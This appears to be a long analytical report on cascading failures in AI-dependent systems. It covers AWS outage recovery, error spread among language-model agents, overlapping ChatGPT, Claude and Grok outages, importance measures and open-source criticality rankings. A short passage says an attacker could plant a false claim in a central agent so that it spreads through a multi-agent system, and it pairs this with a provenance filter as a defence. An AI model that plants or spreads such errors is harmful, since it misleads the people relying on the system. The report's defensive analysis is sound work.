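| From 23:48 | Physical servers gradually lost their leases, which they need before they can start new virtual machines | Renewing a lease requires DynamoDB |
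| 02:25–05:28 | New virtual machines still wouldn't start | So many servers needed new leases that attempts expired before they finished |
| 05:28–10:36 | New machines started, but some had no working network connection | A backlog of network settings had built up |
| From 05:30 | Load balancers, which share traffic among machines, took healthy machines out of service | Health checks tested new machines before their network settings arrived |

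DynamoDB had its address back after 2 hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the way through the outage. Full recovery took much longer because each repair released a backlog into the next system. The clearest example was the system that managed the leases. It had to renew so many at once that it ran out of time and queued the same work again, so it made no progress even though DynamoDB was working. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the machines that managed the leases, which emptied their queues.

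The load balancers then made a shortage worse. Their health checks alternated between pass and fail, which overloaded the checking system. This triggered an automatic switch away from whole groups of data centres, removing capacity that customers needed. Engineers turned off the automatic switching at 9:36 a.m. Starting at 11:23, they gradually relaxed their limits on new requests to avoid another overload.

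The linear model fails here at 2:25 a.m., when the outside loss c returned to zero. It predicts that the other losses should also fall to zero, but the lease system was only then becoming overloaded. Even with gradual recovery added, the model would predict that every system improves from that point. The retry models describe the lease system much better, but nobody outside AWS could have learned from them that it existed.

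Virtual machines that were already running kept working. An AI provider with enough machines running could have continued, but one that adds machines each morning as demand rises would have been unable to add them during business hours on the American east coast. For about an hour and a half, the outage also prevented customers worldwide from using certain logins to run queries on Redshift, a data-analysis service, because Redshift relied on a system in Northern Virginia to look up those logins.

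In one of the smaller failures, AWS's support site switched to another region as designed. The site could also bypass a system that holds account details if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. The insurer's fallback has the same weakness if the gateway switches from A to B only when A stops responding.

### How errors spread between agents

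Wrong answers can also cascade. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), from Australia's Gradient Institute, lists six ways in which groups of language-model agents fail:

- Cascading reliability failures: one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's starting point.
- Communication failures: agents misread each other's messages.
- Monoculture collapse: agents built on the same model share its blind spots.
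- Conformity bias: agents reinforce a mistake by agreeing with each other.
- Deficient theory of mind: agents misjudge what the others know or need.
- Mixed motives: agents pursue goals that conflict.

The report's examples are invented. In one, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents plan for the larger number. But later experiments have tested the report's main claim, that agents tend to accept one another's errors.

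In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building groups of agents. They gave the first agent one false statement and tracked which agents came to rely on it over several rounds. They didn't count agents that repeated the statement only to reject it. They then fitted two rates to the results. β is the chance that an agent adopts the error from one other agent in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent holding the error drops it.

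| How the agents are connected | β | δ | Agents relying on the error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through one central agent | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| In layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| In layers, with links within each layer | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Without a centre | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

Agents almost never corrected themselves, with a fitted rate of at most 2.5% a round. Agents in the group without a centre were the least likely to adopt the error from any one colleague, but they received it from several. If an agent read five colleagues who all held the error, it would have a 90% chance (1 − 0.63⁵) of adopting it in a single round.

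In this model, an error grows at first if βρ(A) is greater than δ. A is the table of who reads whom, and ρ(A), its spectral radius, equals k if every agent reads k others. At the rates for the group without a centre, the self-correction rate δ would have to be about fifteen times as high to stop an error from growing, even if each agent read only one colleague. In a chain with no feedback, ρ(A) is zero, so the condition for growth is never met, but an error can still travel the whole length of the chain.

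The fit is close, but Xie and colleagues chose β and δ to match the curves, so the model describes those experiments and does not forecast how errors would spread among other agents. The experiments show what happens after an error appears but don't measure how often errors appear. An attacker could plant an error, and it would spread most widely from a central agent. Xie and colleagues built a filter that traces where each claim came from, and it prevented the error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs.

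Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, came closer to a forecast. They used three of Alibaba's Qwen models in six arrangements, including chains, votes, debates and hierarchies. They put each question to the agents twice, once as written and once with an error added, and had another model score how much the messages changed. From these pairs they estimated how strongly each agent responds to an error in its input, then combined these estimates along the links between agents to predict the change in the final output.

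The combination uses the same algebra as the insurer's calculation, which adds up losses along paths of one link, two links and so on. The predictions ranked the test conditions well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, against 0.47 for a method that predicted the final change directly. A linear model can therefore be useful for wrong answers as well as lost capacity, provided someone measures the links. But a good ranking doesn't guarantee that the predicted sizes are right, and the scores measure how far a message changed, not the chance that the final answer is wrong.

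Yu and colleagues also used the model to choose which agent should receive extra documents. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, with 16% more text processed. They compared this with agents that got no extra documents, so some of the gain might have occurred whichever agent received them.

Longer chains could weaken errors or add to them. An error that each agent passed on 90% of the time would reach the seventh agent in 53% of runs (0.9⁶), but each extra agent could introduce a new one. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) sets up a test of both effects, with 250 runs each for chains of two and three agents and further runs with five and seven. Adding links between agents brings a similar trade-off, because links carry corrections as well as mistakes. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) examines when a group can have enough links to be reliable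 but not so many that errors take over.

All of these experiments use research tasks and planted errors, so their rates may not apply to an insurer's claims. The insurer could measure its own rate by running 200 test claims through triage twice, once with the correct fraud result and once with a wrong one, and counting how often triage's decision changes. If it changed on 80 claims, the measured rate at which errors pass along that link would be 0.4. The insurer would need a separate test for lost capacity, with the fraud checker slowed by 10%, 20% and then 50% to show whether the losses stay proportional.

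## Testing whether simultaneous failures had a common cause

To estimate β from past outages, an analyst has to decide which of them had a common cause, and timing alone isn't enough to tell. The incidents at Irregular had a single cause although they became public weeks apart, and failures on the same morning can have several causes. A common cause has to be added to the map as a new shared node. If the failures were a cascade, in which one system's failure caused another's, the map needs a link between those systems. If the overlap was a coincidence, the map can stay as it is.

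On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages at the same time. Outages are common, but Walker (2026) pointed out that morning, in *Widespread AI outage underway*, that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. Outsiders know a good deal about when each service failed but much less about why.

### Building the timeline

The analyst should convert all reported times to one time zone and record when errors began separately from when a company announced them. The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of Pacific time. Most come from the companies' status pages and statements, as reported in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

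| UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:37–12:56 | One model, Claude Sonnet 5, has a separate fault |
| 13:23 | Several other Claude models start returning errors |
| 13:30 | Grok goes down on the web, in its apps and in both of its US regions for business customers |
| 13:41 | Anthropic announces that it has identified the cause of Claude's errors |
| 14:43 | A routing error starts to block some users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
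| 14:45–15:15 | Users complain about Google's Gemini, but Google reports no incident |
| 15:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error, though another period of errors follows |
| 16:16 | Claude recovers |
| 16:55 | OpenAI declares its incident over |
| About 17:05 | Grok recovers |

Small gaps in this table don't establish which service failed first. CircleID calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure, although its own times show Claude failing seven minutes earlier. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), users were complaining about ChatGPT by about 14:30, which is 13 minutes before the start time OpenAI gave.

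### What each explanation predicts

It helps to write down what each explanation predicts before looking for more evidence, because almost any new fact can seem to fit a favourite theory.

| Evidence | A shared site failed | Users moved from one service to another | Coincidence | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of onset | Within minutes, in either order | The service receiving the extra users fails later | No pattern | Claude and Grok seven minutes apart, ChatGPT more than an hour later |
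| Requests just before the errors | Normal | Rising at the service that fails later | Normal | No published figures |
| Affected regions | Those that the site serves | Wherever the extra users are | No pattern | Both of Grok's US regions, no details for the others |
| Recovery | When the site returns or the work moves elsewhere | When the extra users leave | No pattern | OpenAI fixed its routing while Claude and Grok still had errors |

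One explanation doesn't have to cover all three services, so the analyst should test Grok and Claude first and then ask separately about ChatGPT.

### Grok and Claude

SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that develops Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It apologised to its "impacted compute partners", but didn't name them or explain what had failed. Anthropic, which rents capacity from SpaceX in Memphis, attributed its own outage to an infrastructure issue.

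*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. In its June prospectus, SpaceX said that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to lease about 325,000 chips at two sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. By October the companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. An analyst could have added this link to a dependency map in June, but SpaceX's later filings refer only to a "Customer B", which supplied 34.5% of third-quarter revenue. Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic in late October.

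SpaceXAI didn't say which Memphis site had failed. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists Anthropic as that site's only user, while Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. The sites are far apart, and *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away. A failure at Colossus 1 alone should therefore not have affected SpaceXAI's Grok, so the failure was more likely at Colossus 2, which Anthropic and SpaceXAI both use.

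The timing also supports a link. IsDown, which tracks status pages, counted 5 major incidents at Anthropic in its *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) and 16 in its *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026), a rate of about 130 a year. At that rate, the chance that one begins within 15 minutes before or after a given Grok outage is about 0.7%. If all incidents happened in working hours, the chance would be about 2.5%.

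However, the lease shows only that Anthropic has machines in Memphis. Those machines may have been training new models that morning rather than serving customers. Anthropic also uses other companies' data centres, so losing Memphis should cause only a partial outage. Claude's outage was partial, but many outages are. The AI-written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) mentions "overloaded" errors, which Anthropic's updates on the same page do not mention. A loss of machines could cause such errors, but so could a rush of users.

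Anthropic didn't blame a cloud provider on 3 September, which is slight evidence against a link between the Grok and Claude outages. On 28 August it had blamed "an issue with an upstream cloud provider" for a different outage, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. It may have had commercial reasons for saying less the second time. A shared site still seems the most likely explanation, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have confirmed or denied it since.

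### ChatGPT

No similar evidence connects ChatGPT to Memphis. Epoch AI doesn't list OpenAI as a user of either site, and OpenAI's routing error began 80 minutes after Claude's errors. A routing error, which sends requests to the wrong place or drops them, can easily happen without a rival's outage. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) attributes a 78-minute disruption to Claude in December 2025 to a routing mistake. Anthropic published that explanation the same day, in more detail than any of the three companies appears to have given for September.

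Early coverage blamed Microsoft's Azure cloud. Notebookcheck found no matching entry in Azure's status history, and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports no downtime at Amazon's or Google's clouds either. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally. A missing entry on a status page is weaker evidence than a denial, because companies choose what to post.

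ITPro also reports a theory from users on X that people locked out of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of the failures fits this theory, and overload models show how this could happen. A partial precedent occurred in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity had outages on the same morning. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) attributes Perplexity's trouble to a surge in requests.

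The rest of the evidence mostly counts against this theory. OpenAI reported a routing error, not a lack of capacity, and fixed it while Claude and Grok were still having problems, so any extra users would still have been there. (The second period of errors is harder to judge because OpenAI gave no cause for it.) ChatGPT may also be too big for Claude's and Grok's users to overwhelm. American reports on Downdetector, a site that collects complaints, peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT and about 2,600 for Claude and Grok together. If complaints were proportional to users, and every Claude and Grok user had switched, ChatGPT's traffic would have risen by only about 7%. This estimate is crude, especially for Codex, because one programmer's coding agents can send far more requests than a casual user.

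OpenAI could test the theory with a graph of requests per minute. A sharp rise between 13:30 and 14:43 would support it, and a level line would rule it out.

### How often coincidence would produce an overlap

Suppose three services each have λ outages a year at random times, and each outage lasts L years. A given service is then down for a share λL of the time. The expected number of times a year that all three are down together is approximately

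3λ(λL)²

If each of the three services has λ outages a year, each lasting L years, and the outages are independent, the chance that the other two are already down when an outage starts is about (λL)². The services have 3λ outages a year between them, so all three are down at once about 3λ(λL)² times a year. With 20 three-hour outages a year each, λL is 60/8,760, or 0.0068, and all three overlap 60 × 0.0068² = 0.0028 times a year, or about once in 350 years.

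The result depends heavily on what counts as an outage. The table uses real figures for Claude and OpenAI but still assumes 20 three-hour outages a year for Grok. IsDown found no incidents for Grok's developer in January or February, which may reflect how the developer reports incidents more than how reliable its service is.

| What counts as an outage | Claude, per year | OpenAI, per year | All three overlap by chance |
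|---|---|---|---|
| Downtime implied by published uptime figures | 53 hours | 32 hours | Once in 770 years |
| Major incidents, assumed to last three hours | 130 | 6 | Once in 180 years |
| Every incident on the status pages | 490, totalling 2,300 hours | 230, totalling 770 hours | Once in ten months |

The first row uses the 90-day figures that Notebookcheck collected (99.4% for Claude's website and 99.64% for ChatGPT) and assumes that outages last three hours. The other rows scale up IsDown's counts for January and February. Status pages list many partial incidents that barely affect the uptime figure. OpenAI listed 36 incidents in July, for example, and still reported 100% uptime for Codex over a 90-day period that included 3 September. The middle row is probably the best match for outages as disruptive as September's, but its OpenAI figure comes from a single major incident in two months.

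Outages also aren't spread evenly through the week. Traffic is heaviest in working hours, and engineers make most of their changes then. In the extreme case, where every outage falls within the same ten hours each weekday, outages are confined to 50 of the week's 168 hours, and triple overlaps become (168/50)² ≈ 11 times as common. The 350-year figure then falls to about 31 years. Eckhardt and Lee's argument is the same, except that it concerns hard inputs rather than hours that are hard for every service.

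People also notice whichever services happen to fail together. Including Gemini makes four possible groups of three, and if it is as failure-prone as the others, outages should overlap by chance in one of those groups about every eight years. IsDown's January report covers nine AI providers, which form 84 groups of three. If all nine had the same record, outages would overlap in some group every four or five months, although few people would notice most of them.

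A rare coincidence can still be the right explanation for simultaneous failures if shared causes are even rarer. If chance produced simultaneous failures once every eight years on average and shared causes produced them once every two years, a fifth of them would be coincidences.

OpenAI listed 55 incidents in July and August. At that rate, the chance of one beginning during any three-hour period, such as Claude's outage on 3 September, is about 11%, and perhaps three times that in working hours. For major incidents alone, the chance is under 1% even in working hours. Coincidence is a reasonable working assumption for ChatGPT because its outage had a separate stated cause, but the outage was large enough that a common cause can't be ruled out.

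### Correcting the map and the estimate of β

A company that uses Claude with Grok as its fallback should add SpaceXAI's Memphis site to its map and connect both services to it. It should mark Claude's connection as a lease and note that the lease's role on 3 September is unconfirmed. Grok's two US regions belong in the same failure domain for faults at Memphis, because both went down that morning. ChatGPT needs no connection to the site, but the company can list the theory about users switching as one to test.

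The company should estimate β twice, once counting the Claude–Grok overlap as shared and once not counting it as shared. If ChatGPT's overlap with the other two was a coincidence, the company should leave it out, because the second term of the beta-factor formula already accounts for coincidences.

The map should also record explanations that the analyst has rejected, because other sources still repeat them. OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, still mentions a possible link to Azure. It also dates the outages to 3 June 2024, perhaps through confusion with the earlier overlap. The entry lists Cursor among the affected services, which would be interesting if correct, because Cursor is the third user of Colossus 2. But Cursor's tool also relies on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could have failed without any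 problem in Memphis.

*Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) describes an overlap with a well-established cause. In June 2025, Google Cloud copied a faulty quota policy around the world within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare then lost several services for 2 hours and 28 minutes because one of its storage systems relied on outside storage that failed in the Google outage. The evidence covers the original fault, the path to the second company and the matching times. For Claude and Grok, only the times and a possible path are public.

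### The American outages of November 2026

Two months later, a series of large outages in the United States raised the same question about companies with much less in common. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists the following.

| Date | Organisation | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A bug introduced in July, which spread worldwide when regional safeguards failed |
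| 13 November | Workday, a business software company | An unintended connection between its disaster-recovery system and its live databases |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Overloaded routers |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A technical problem, with no details |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in hardware at its own sites |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |

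Kerravala concludes that, as far as anyone can tell, the outages were unrelated. However, Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports an explanation that covers several of them. Jay Clayton, the American director of national intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks and said that companies were patching security flaws "on much larger scale" than before. AI models have recently found thousands of such flaws. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company now has to release fixes immediately, with less careful testing than before. Companies also used to install many patches at weekends, when mistakes affected fewer people, but now install them midweek.

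A shared rush could make every company's outages more frequent in the same weeks, producing clusters even if the companies have no connection. Whether the rush counts as a common cause depends on how broadly one reads the definition. No single event took down both Microsoft and Apple, and it would be wrong to link them on a map.

If outages of this size normally happen once a week across the country, the probability of six or more in six days is about 1 in 3,800. If the rush tripled the rate, the probability would rise to about 1 in 21, even though every outage was still independent of the others. It therefore makes sense to call the rush a shared condition and keep "common cause" for something more specific, such as a faulty patch that took down two companies that had installed it.

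The evidence also doesn't prove that the rush caused these outages. Microsoft's bug from July had been dormant for months, and Deutscher reports that a second bug appeared only the day before the outage. Apple's update was a recent change, but it is unclear from the stated cause whether it was a security fix. Workday's unintended connection has no obvious link to patching. Accounts of the FAA failure conflict. Kerravala describes old, overloaded routers, while Barmann describes a router that staff had just installed. Barmann adds that nobody could yet say whether the cause was faulty hardware, tampering or a mistake, which is hard to reconcile with the official statement ruling out an attack.

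The companies' change records would provide a much better test. They would show what each company had installed before its outage, whether the change fixed a security flaw and whether AI had found that flaw. Investigators would also need the share of patches that caused outages in earlier months, because a company that installs three times as many patches with the same care should expect about three times as many failures.

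A shared condition would matter to the insurer even if its two providers had nothing else in common. If all their downtime fell in the same half of the year, chance overlaps alone would leave the customer agent without a model for 26 minutes a year instead of 13.

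## Why the most important links are hard to identify in advance

Outage records help the insurer correct its map after a failure, but the insurer has to choose which links to protect beforehand. Reliability engineers make such choices with *importance measures*, which rank components by how much each contributes to the failure of the whole system. These measures work well on a complete map, but on the insurer's incomplete map they rank the gateway first, even though the building that A and B share accounts for more than twice as much of the risk.

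### Three importance measures

Suppose the customer agent fails if the gateway fails or if both providers fail at once. The gateway is down 0.02% of the time (a more reliable gateway than the one in the earlier downtime estimate), and each provider is down 0.5% of the time. If these failures are independent, the agent's chance of being down at any moment is

Q = 0.0002 + 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000225

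or about two hours a year. Let Q(i down) be the agent's chance of failure when component i is down, and Q(i up) its chance of failure when i is working. Haugen and Rausand define the three measures in *Importance of Basic Events*.

- *Birnbaum importance* is Q(i down) − Q(i up), the extra chance of failure when i is down. Zygmunt Birnbaum proposed it in 1969.
- *Fussell–Vesely importance* is, roughly, the share of the total risk that comes from combinations of failures that include i.
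- *Risk achievement worth* is Q(i down)/Q, the number of times the risk multiplies when i is down.

| | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 1.00 | 89% | 4,444 |
| Provider A | 0.005 | 11% | 23 |
| Provider B | 0.005 | 11% | 23 |

The gateway ranks far ahead on all three measures. The next calculation adds the data centre, which is down 0.05% of the time and takes both providers down with it. Each provider's total downtime stays at 0.5%, which leaves 0.45% for its separate failures.

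Q = 0.0002 + 0.0005 + 0.0045 × 0.0045 = 0.00072

The risk is 3.2 times as high, or 6.3 hours a year.

| | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 1.00 | 69% | 1,388 |
| Gateway | 1.00 | 28% | 1,388 |
| Provider A or B, separate failures | 0.0045 | 3% | 7 |

The data centre and the gateway have the same risk achievement worth because losing either one stops the agent. The data centre has the higher Fussell–Vesely importance because it is down more often. The gateway's risk achievement worth has also dropped by two thirds, although the gateway has not changed, because the measure divides by the total risk. A map that omits risks therefore makes every component on it look more important than it is.

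Which measure to use depends on the decision. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), who defined measures of this kind for the American nuclear regulator, distinguished between a feature's importance for reducing risk further and its importance for keeping risk at its present level. The Fussell–Vesely measure suits the first purpose, and risk achievement worth suits the second.

Haugen and Rausand note that Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on how often the component itself fails, and say one may regard this as a weakness. It's closer to an advantage when attacks cause the failures, because the failure rate is then unknown.

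### Ranking by position in the network

Many analysts have a map but no failure rates, so they rank nodes by position. *Degree* is the number of links a node has, counted here as the number of nodes that depend on it directly. *Betweenness* is the number of shortest routes between other nodes that pass through a given node (if a pair has two equally short routes, each counts as half). Motter and Lai used the same quantity for a node's load.

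The table applies both to the insurer's corrected map, with arrows running from each system to what it needs.

| Node | Degree | Betweenness | Share of the customer agent's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 3 | 3 | 28% |
| Provider A | 2 | 1.5 | 3% |
| Provider B | 2 | 1.5 | 3% |
| Data centre | 2 | 0 | 69% |

The data centre has a betweenness of zero because every route ends there and none passes through it. Anything at the bottom of a supply chain gets the same score. Betweenness is useful for finding intermediaries, but it's a poor way to find the buildings and power supplies that everything else depends on.

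DebtRank, which Stefano Battiston and colleagues introduced in 2012 to study banks, accounts for the strength of links. It starts with one node in distress and follows the losses from node to node. Each node passes on its loss only once, so the same loss isn't counted repeatedly when links form a loop. The score is the share of the network's total value that the other nodes lose.

Suppose the three systems are equally valuable and the link strengths are those in the insurer's linear model. If the fraud checker fails completely, triage loses 40% of its work and the customer agent loses 20%, so the fraud checker's DebtRank is (0.4 + 0.2)/3, or 20%. Triage scores 22% and the customer agent 14%. If the gateway were added to the map, it would score 100%, because all three systems stop without it.

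### A small number of critical firms

*Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on how importance is distributed in a real network. The study used Hungarian value-added tax records from 2017 to reconstruct the supply links among 91,595 companies. It then simulated each company's failure, which could spread to customers short of supplies and to suppliers short of orders. A company's *economic systemic risk index* (ESRI) is the share of the network's output that its failure would affect if no other company replaced it.

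Just 32 companies, or 0.035% of the total, had an index of about 23%, and only 165 scored above 1%. About two thirds of these 32 supply one another with essential inputs, so if one stops, they all stop. The rest supply that core, and some of them are small.

Among most companies, size explained 90% of the variation in the index (on logarithmic scales). But the 32 companies with the highest index values ranged in size by a factor of about 10,000, and Diem and colleagues conclude that size can't predict extreme values at all. A regulator that examined only the largest companies would therefore miss some of the most dangerous ones.

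The result depends on which inputs a company needs to keep working, and Diem and colleagues tried four assumptions about this. Losing half of an essential input halves the company's output, however much it has of everything else, while losing a non-essential input reduces output only in proportion to that input's share.

| Assumption | Companies in the top group | Output affected by each |
|---|---|---|
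| Manufacturers and other physical producers need their physical inputs, and no other input is essential | 32 | 23% |
| Physical producers need all their inputs, and service firms need none | 47 | 23% |
| Every company needs all its inputs | 66 | 42% |
| No input is essential | No such group | – |

The first row, their most realistic case, assumes that customers can manage without service firms' products in the short term, so a cloud company or model provider would have little chance of reaching the top group. That assumption may have been reasonable for a Hungarian factory in 2017, but it would be wrong for the insurer, which can't triage claims for even an hour without provider A.

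Later work suggests that small critical groups are common. *ESRIcascade.jl* (2026), which describes software for computing the index faster, reports that researchers have found similar groups in the supply networks of several other countries. Nobody appears to have published such an index for AI suppliers.

### Missing links

Researchers test how data errors affect node rankings by taking a network they treat as complete, adding or deleting links, and ranking the nodes again. *Robustness of Network Measures to Link Errors* (Platig, Ott and Girvan, 2013) tests degree, betweenness and dynamical importance, which is how far the network's spectral radius would fall if the node were removed. It derives formulas for the effect of false and missing links, which closely match its simulations.

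*Sampling from Social Networks with Attributes* (2017) reviews earlier studies and finds that estimates generally get worse as coverage falls, but how quickly varies widely with the measure, the network and the kind of error. Larger and more centralised networks usually cope better when nodes are missing at random. One of the reviewed studies also simulated networks in which a single node appears as two, which is the mistake the insurer made with the data centre.

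These studies are less reassuring than they seem. Missing links in a supply map aren't random, since commercial secrecy hides the deepest ones most often. A common measure of ranking accuracy can also give a high score to a ranking that badly misplaces the most important node. *The impact of partially missing communities on the reliability of centrality measures* (2017) uses Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of nodes in the true ranking with their order in the faulty one. A tau of 1 means that every pair is in the right order. If a ranking of 100 nodes is perfect except that the most important node is at the bottom, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order, and tau is still 0.96. The comparison also covers only nodes that appear in both networks, so leaving a data centre off the map wouldn't count as an error in its own position.

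Missing links are most likely to hide the kind of node the insurer is looking for. Suppose an analyst has a 90% chance of finding each link. If a library has 100 direct users, the analyst will find about 90 of them, and the library will stay near the top of any ranking. But a building that lies three links below each of two systems will appear as shared only if the analyst finds all six links, which has a 53% chance (0.9⁶).

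Missing links can instead be inferred, but this recovers the overall shape of the ranking better than it identifies which companies belong where. *Inferring supply networks from mobile phone data* (2021) reconstructed a national supply network without tax records and computed the same index as Diem and colleagues. The top group had 65 companies in one version of the reconstructed network, but about 50 when each company was given its median score across many versions. A top group appears either way, but whether some companies belong to it seems to depend on which plausible network is correct.

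### Thresholds and combinations

Even a complete map can give a misleading ranking if a component has no effect until it reaches a limit. For example, if Provider B's cap is 100 requests a minute and the fraud checker uses 60, the fallback works as long as the customer agent needs no more than 40. An analyst who computed the cap's importance in a quiet month would get zero. Diem and colleagues' four assumptions have a similar effect on a larger scale, because the critical group disappears when every loss is assumed to be proportional.

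Other components matter only in combination. Suppose the insurer adds a third provider, C, as a second fallback, and all three fail independently 0.5% of the time, ignoring the data centre for now. All three are down together 0.005³ of the time, so almost all the remaining risk comes from the gateway. Each provider now has a Fussell–Vesely importance of 0.06% and a risk achievement worth of 1.1.

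One rule used in the nuclear industry counts a component as highly significant if its Fussell–Vesely importance is above 0.5% and its risk achievement worth is above 2, or if the first measure is above 10% or the second is above 100. None of the three providers would meet this standard, so the insurer might stop checking them so carefully.

| Change | Effect on the customer agent's downtime |
|---|---|
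| One provider's downtime rises from 0.5% to 5% | Up 0.6% |
| All three providers' downtime rises from 0.5% to 5% | Up 62% |

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the American nuclear regulator on safety, described this problem in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). A group of components can be significant even if no single member is, and some decisions affect the whole group. The committee added that incomplete assessments of fires and human performance distort importance measures, and that nobody knew how the thresholds related to the risk of damage to a reactor core. Some plant operators had given up importance measures and instead looked for sets of components that would be enough to keep the plant safe.

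An analyst can calculate a group's importance the same way as a single component's, by removing all its members at once. There are too many groups to test them all, so it makes sense to start with fallbacks and systems that check one another, as in the search for interactions.

### Changing conditions and attackers

Importance also changes from hour to hour. While provider A is down, the customer agent has only B, and B's Birnbaum importance rises from 0.005 to almost 1. A ranking based on yearly averages places B well below the gateway, yet for the 44 hours a year when A is down, losing either B or the gateway would stop the agent. A storm could have a similar effect by doubling the number of claims and using up the spare capacity under B's cap. Temporary changes to procedure can also affect importance, as when LiteLLM relaxed its rule for approving releases in the week of its second compromise.

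Attackers can also read public rankings. If compromising any of ten libraries would do equal damage and defenders secure the top five on the list, an attacker can pick one of the other five. The Hungarian data are an extreme case, with 32 companies that would each affect about the same share of output. Protecting 31 of them against a deliberate attack would still leave one equally damaging target.

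An attacker can also change the data that a ranking relies on. Many rankings treat a larger number of active contributors as a sign of health, so an attacker who joins a project and contributes useful work, as one did with XZ Utils, makes the project look safer.

### Log4j, XZ Utils and the lists that came before them

Log4j is a Java library that programs use to record events. In November 2021 a member of Alibaba's security team found that anyone who could get a program to record a certain line of text could make it download and run malicious code. Brookings' *How to prioritize the improvement of open source software security* reports that potentially tens of millions of devices used Log4j, and that there were more than 800,000 attacks within days of the patch.

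XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent years helping its tired maintainer, gained the right to publish releases, and hid a backdoor in them that would have let its owner run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed the backdoor and revealed it on 29 March 2024.

Several organisations had already tried to rank open-source software by importance. The Core Infrastructure Initiative, a Linux Foundation project, published a census of 428 projects in 2015, after a serious flaw was discovered in the encryption library OpenSSL. Nesbitt (2026) reassessed its ranking in *Revisiting the 2015 open source census*. In that census, XZ Utils ranked 254th, with 6 points out of 13.

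The census gave points for features such as past vulnerabilities, popularity, use of C and network exposure. The most points, up to 5, went to projects with no contributors in the past year. XZ had five recorded contributors, so it got none of those points, although Nesbitt says that one exhausted person was doing the work. The formula was designed to find abandoned projects, so Jia Tan's arrival would have moved XZ even further down the list. A human reviewer judged the risk better, writing beside the entry, "Vital, a vulnerability here could be very serious", and adding that few people contributed to the project.

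The top of the list was more successful. Libexpat, a parser ranked first, had almost no maintenance at the time. It received funding because of the census, later had many reported vulnerabilities, and now has active maintainers. Rsync, ranked 12th, had six vulnerabilities in early 2025, one of them critical. Nesbitt thinks assigning an engineer to each of the top 50 projects would have caught real problems. That's plausible, but he doesn't count the serious flaws found in the bottom 50, so it's hard to say how much better the ranking was than choosing popular C libraries at random.

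Log4j was absent from the 2015 census because the census started from packages on Debian, a version of Linux, and concentrated on software written in C. Sudo and polkit were also absent, and both turned out to have serious flaws that were about a decade old. No scoring formula could have found any of the three, because the selection had already excluded them.

Harvard and the Linux Foundation then started a second census, based on what companies ran in their own applications, and published a preliminary version in February 2020. Wheeler (2020), in *Census II Report on Open Source Software*, stresses that this version did not definitively identify the most critical packages. DevClass lists the census's ten most used packages outside JavaScript, which include the Java logging libraries logback-core and slf4j but not log4j, another Java logging library.

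The Linux Foundation's *Census II of Free and Open Source Software* ranks log4j 38th among packages outside JavaScript's npm registry that applications use directly. The entry gives only the name "log4j", which could mean the old first version or log4j-core, the part of the second version that contained the flaw. The full report used data from 2020 but appeared in 2022, a few months after the flaw was disclosed. If it had been published earlier, the same data could have shown defenders that log4j was widely used, but 37 other packages would have ranked higher, and the ranking contained no information about this flaw.

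The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has an automated alternative. OpenSSF's *Criticality Score* rates a project's influence and importance from 0 to 1, using an algorithm by the programmer Rob Pike. It combines signals S₁, S₂ and so on, each with a weight α and a threshold T:

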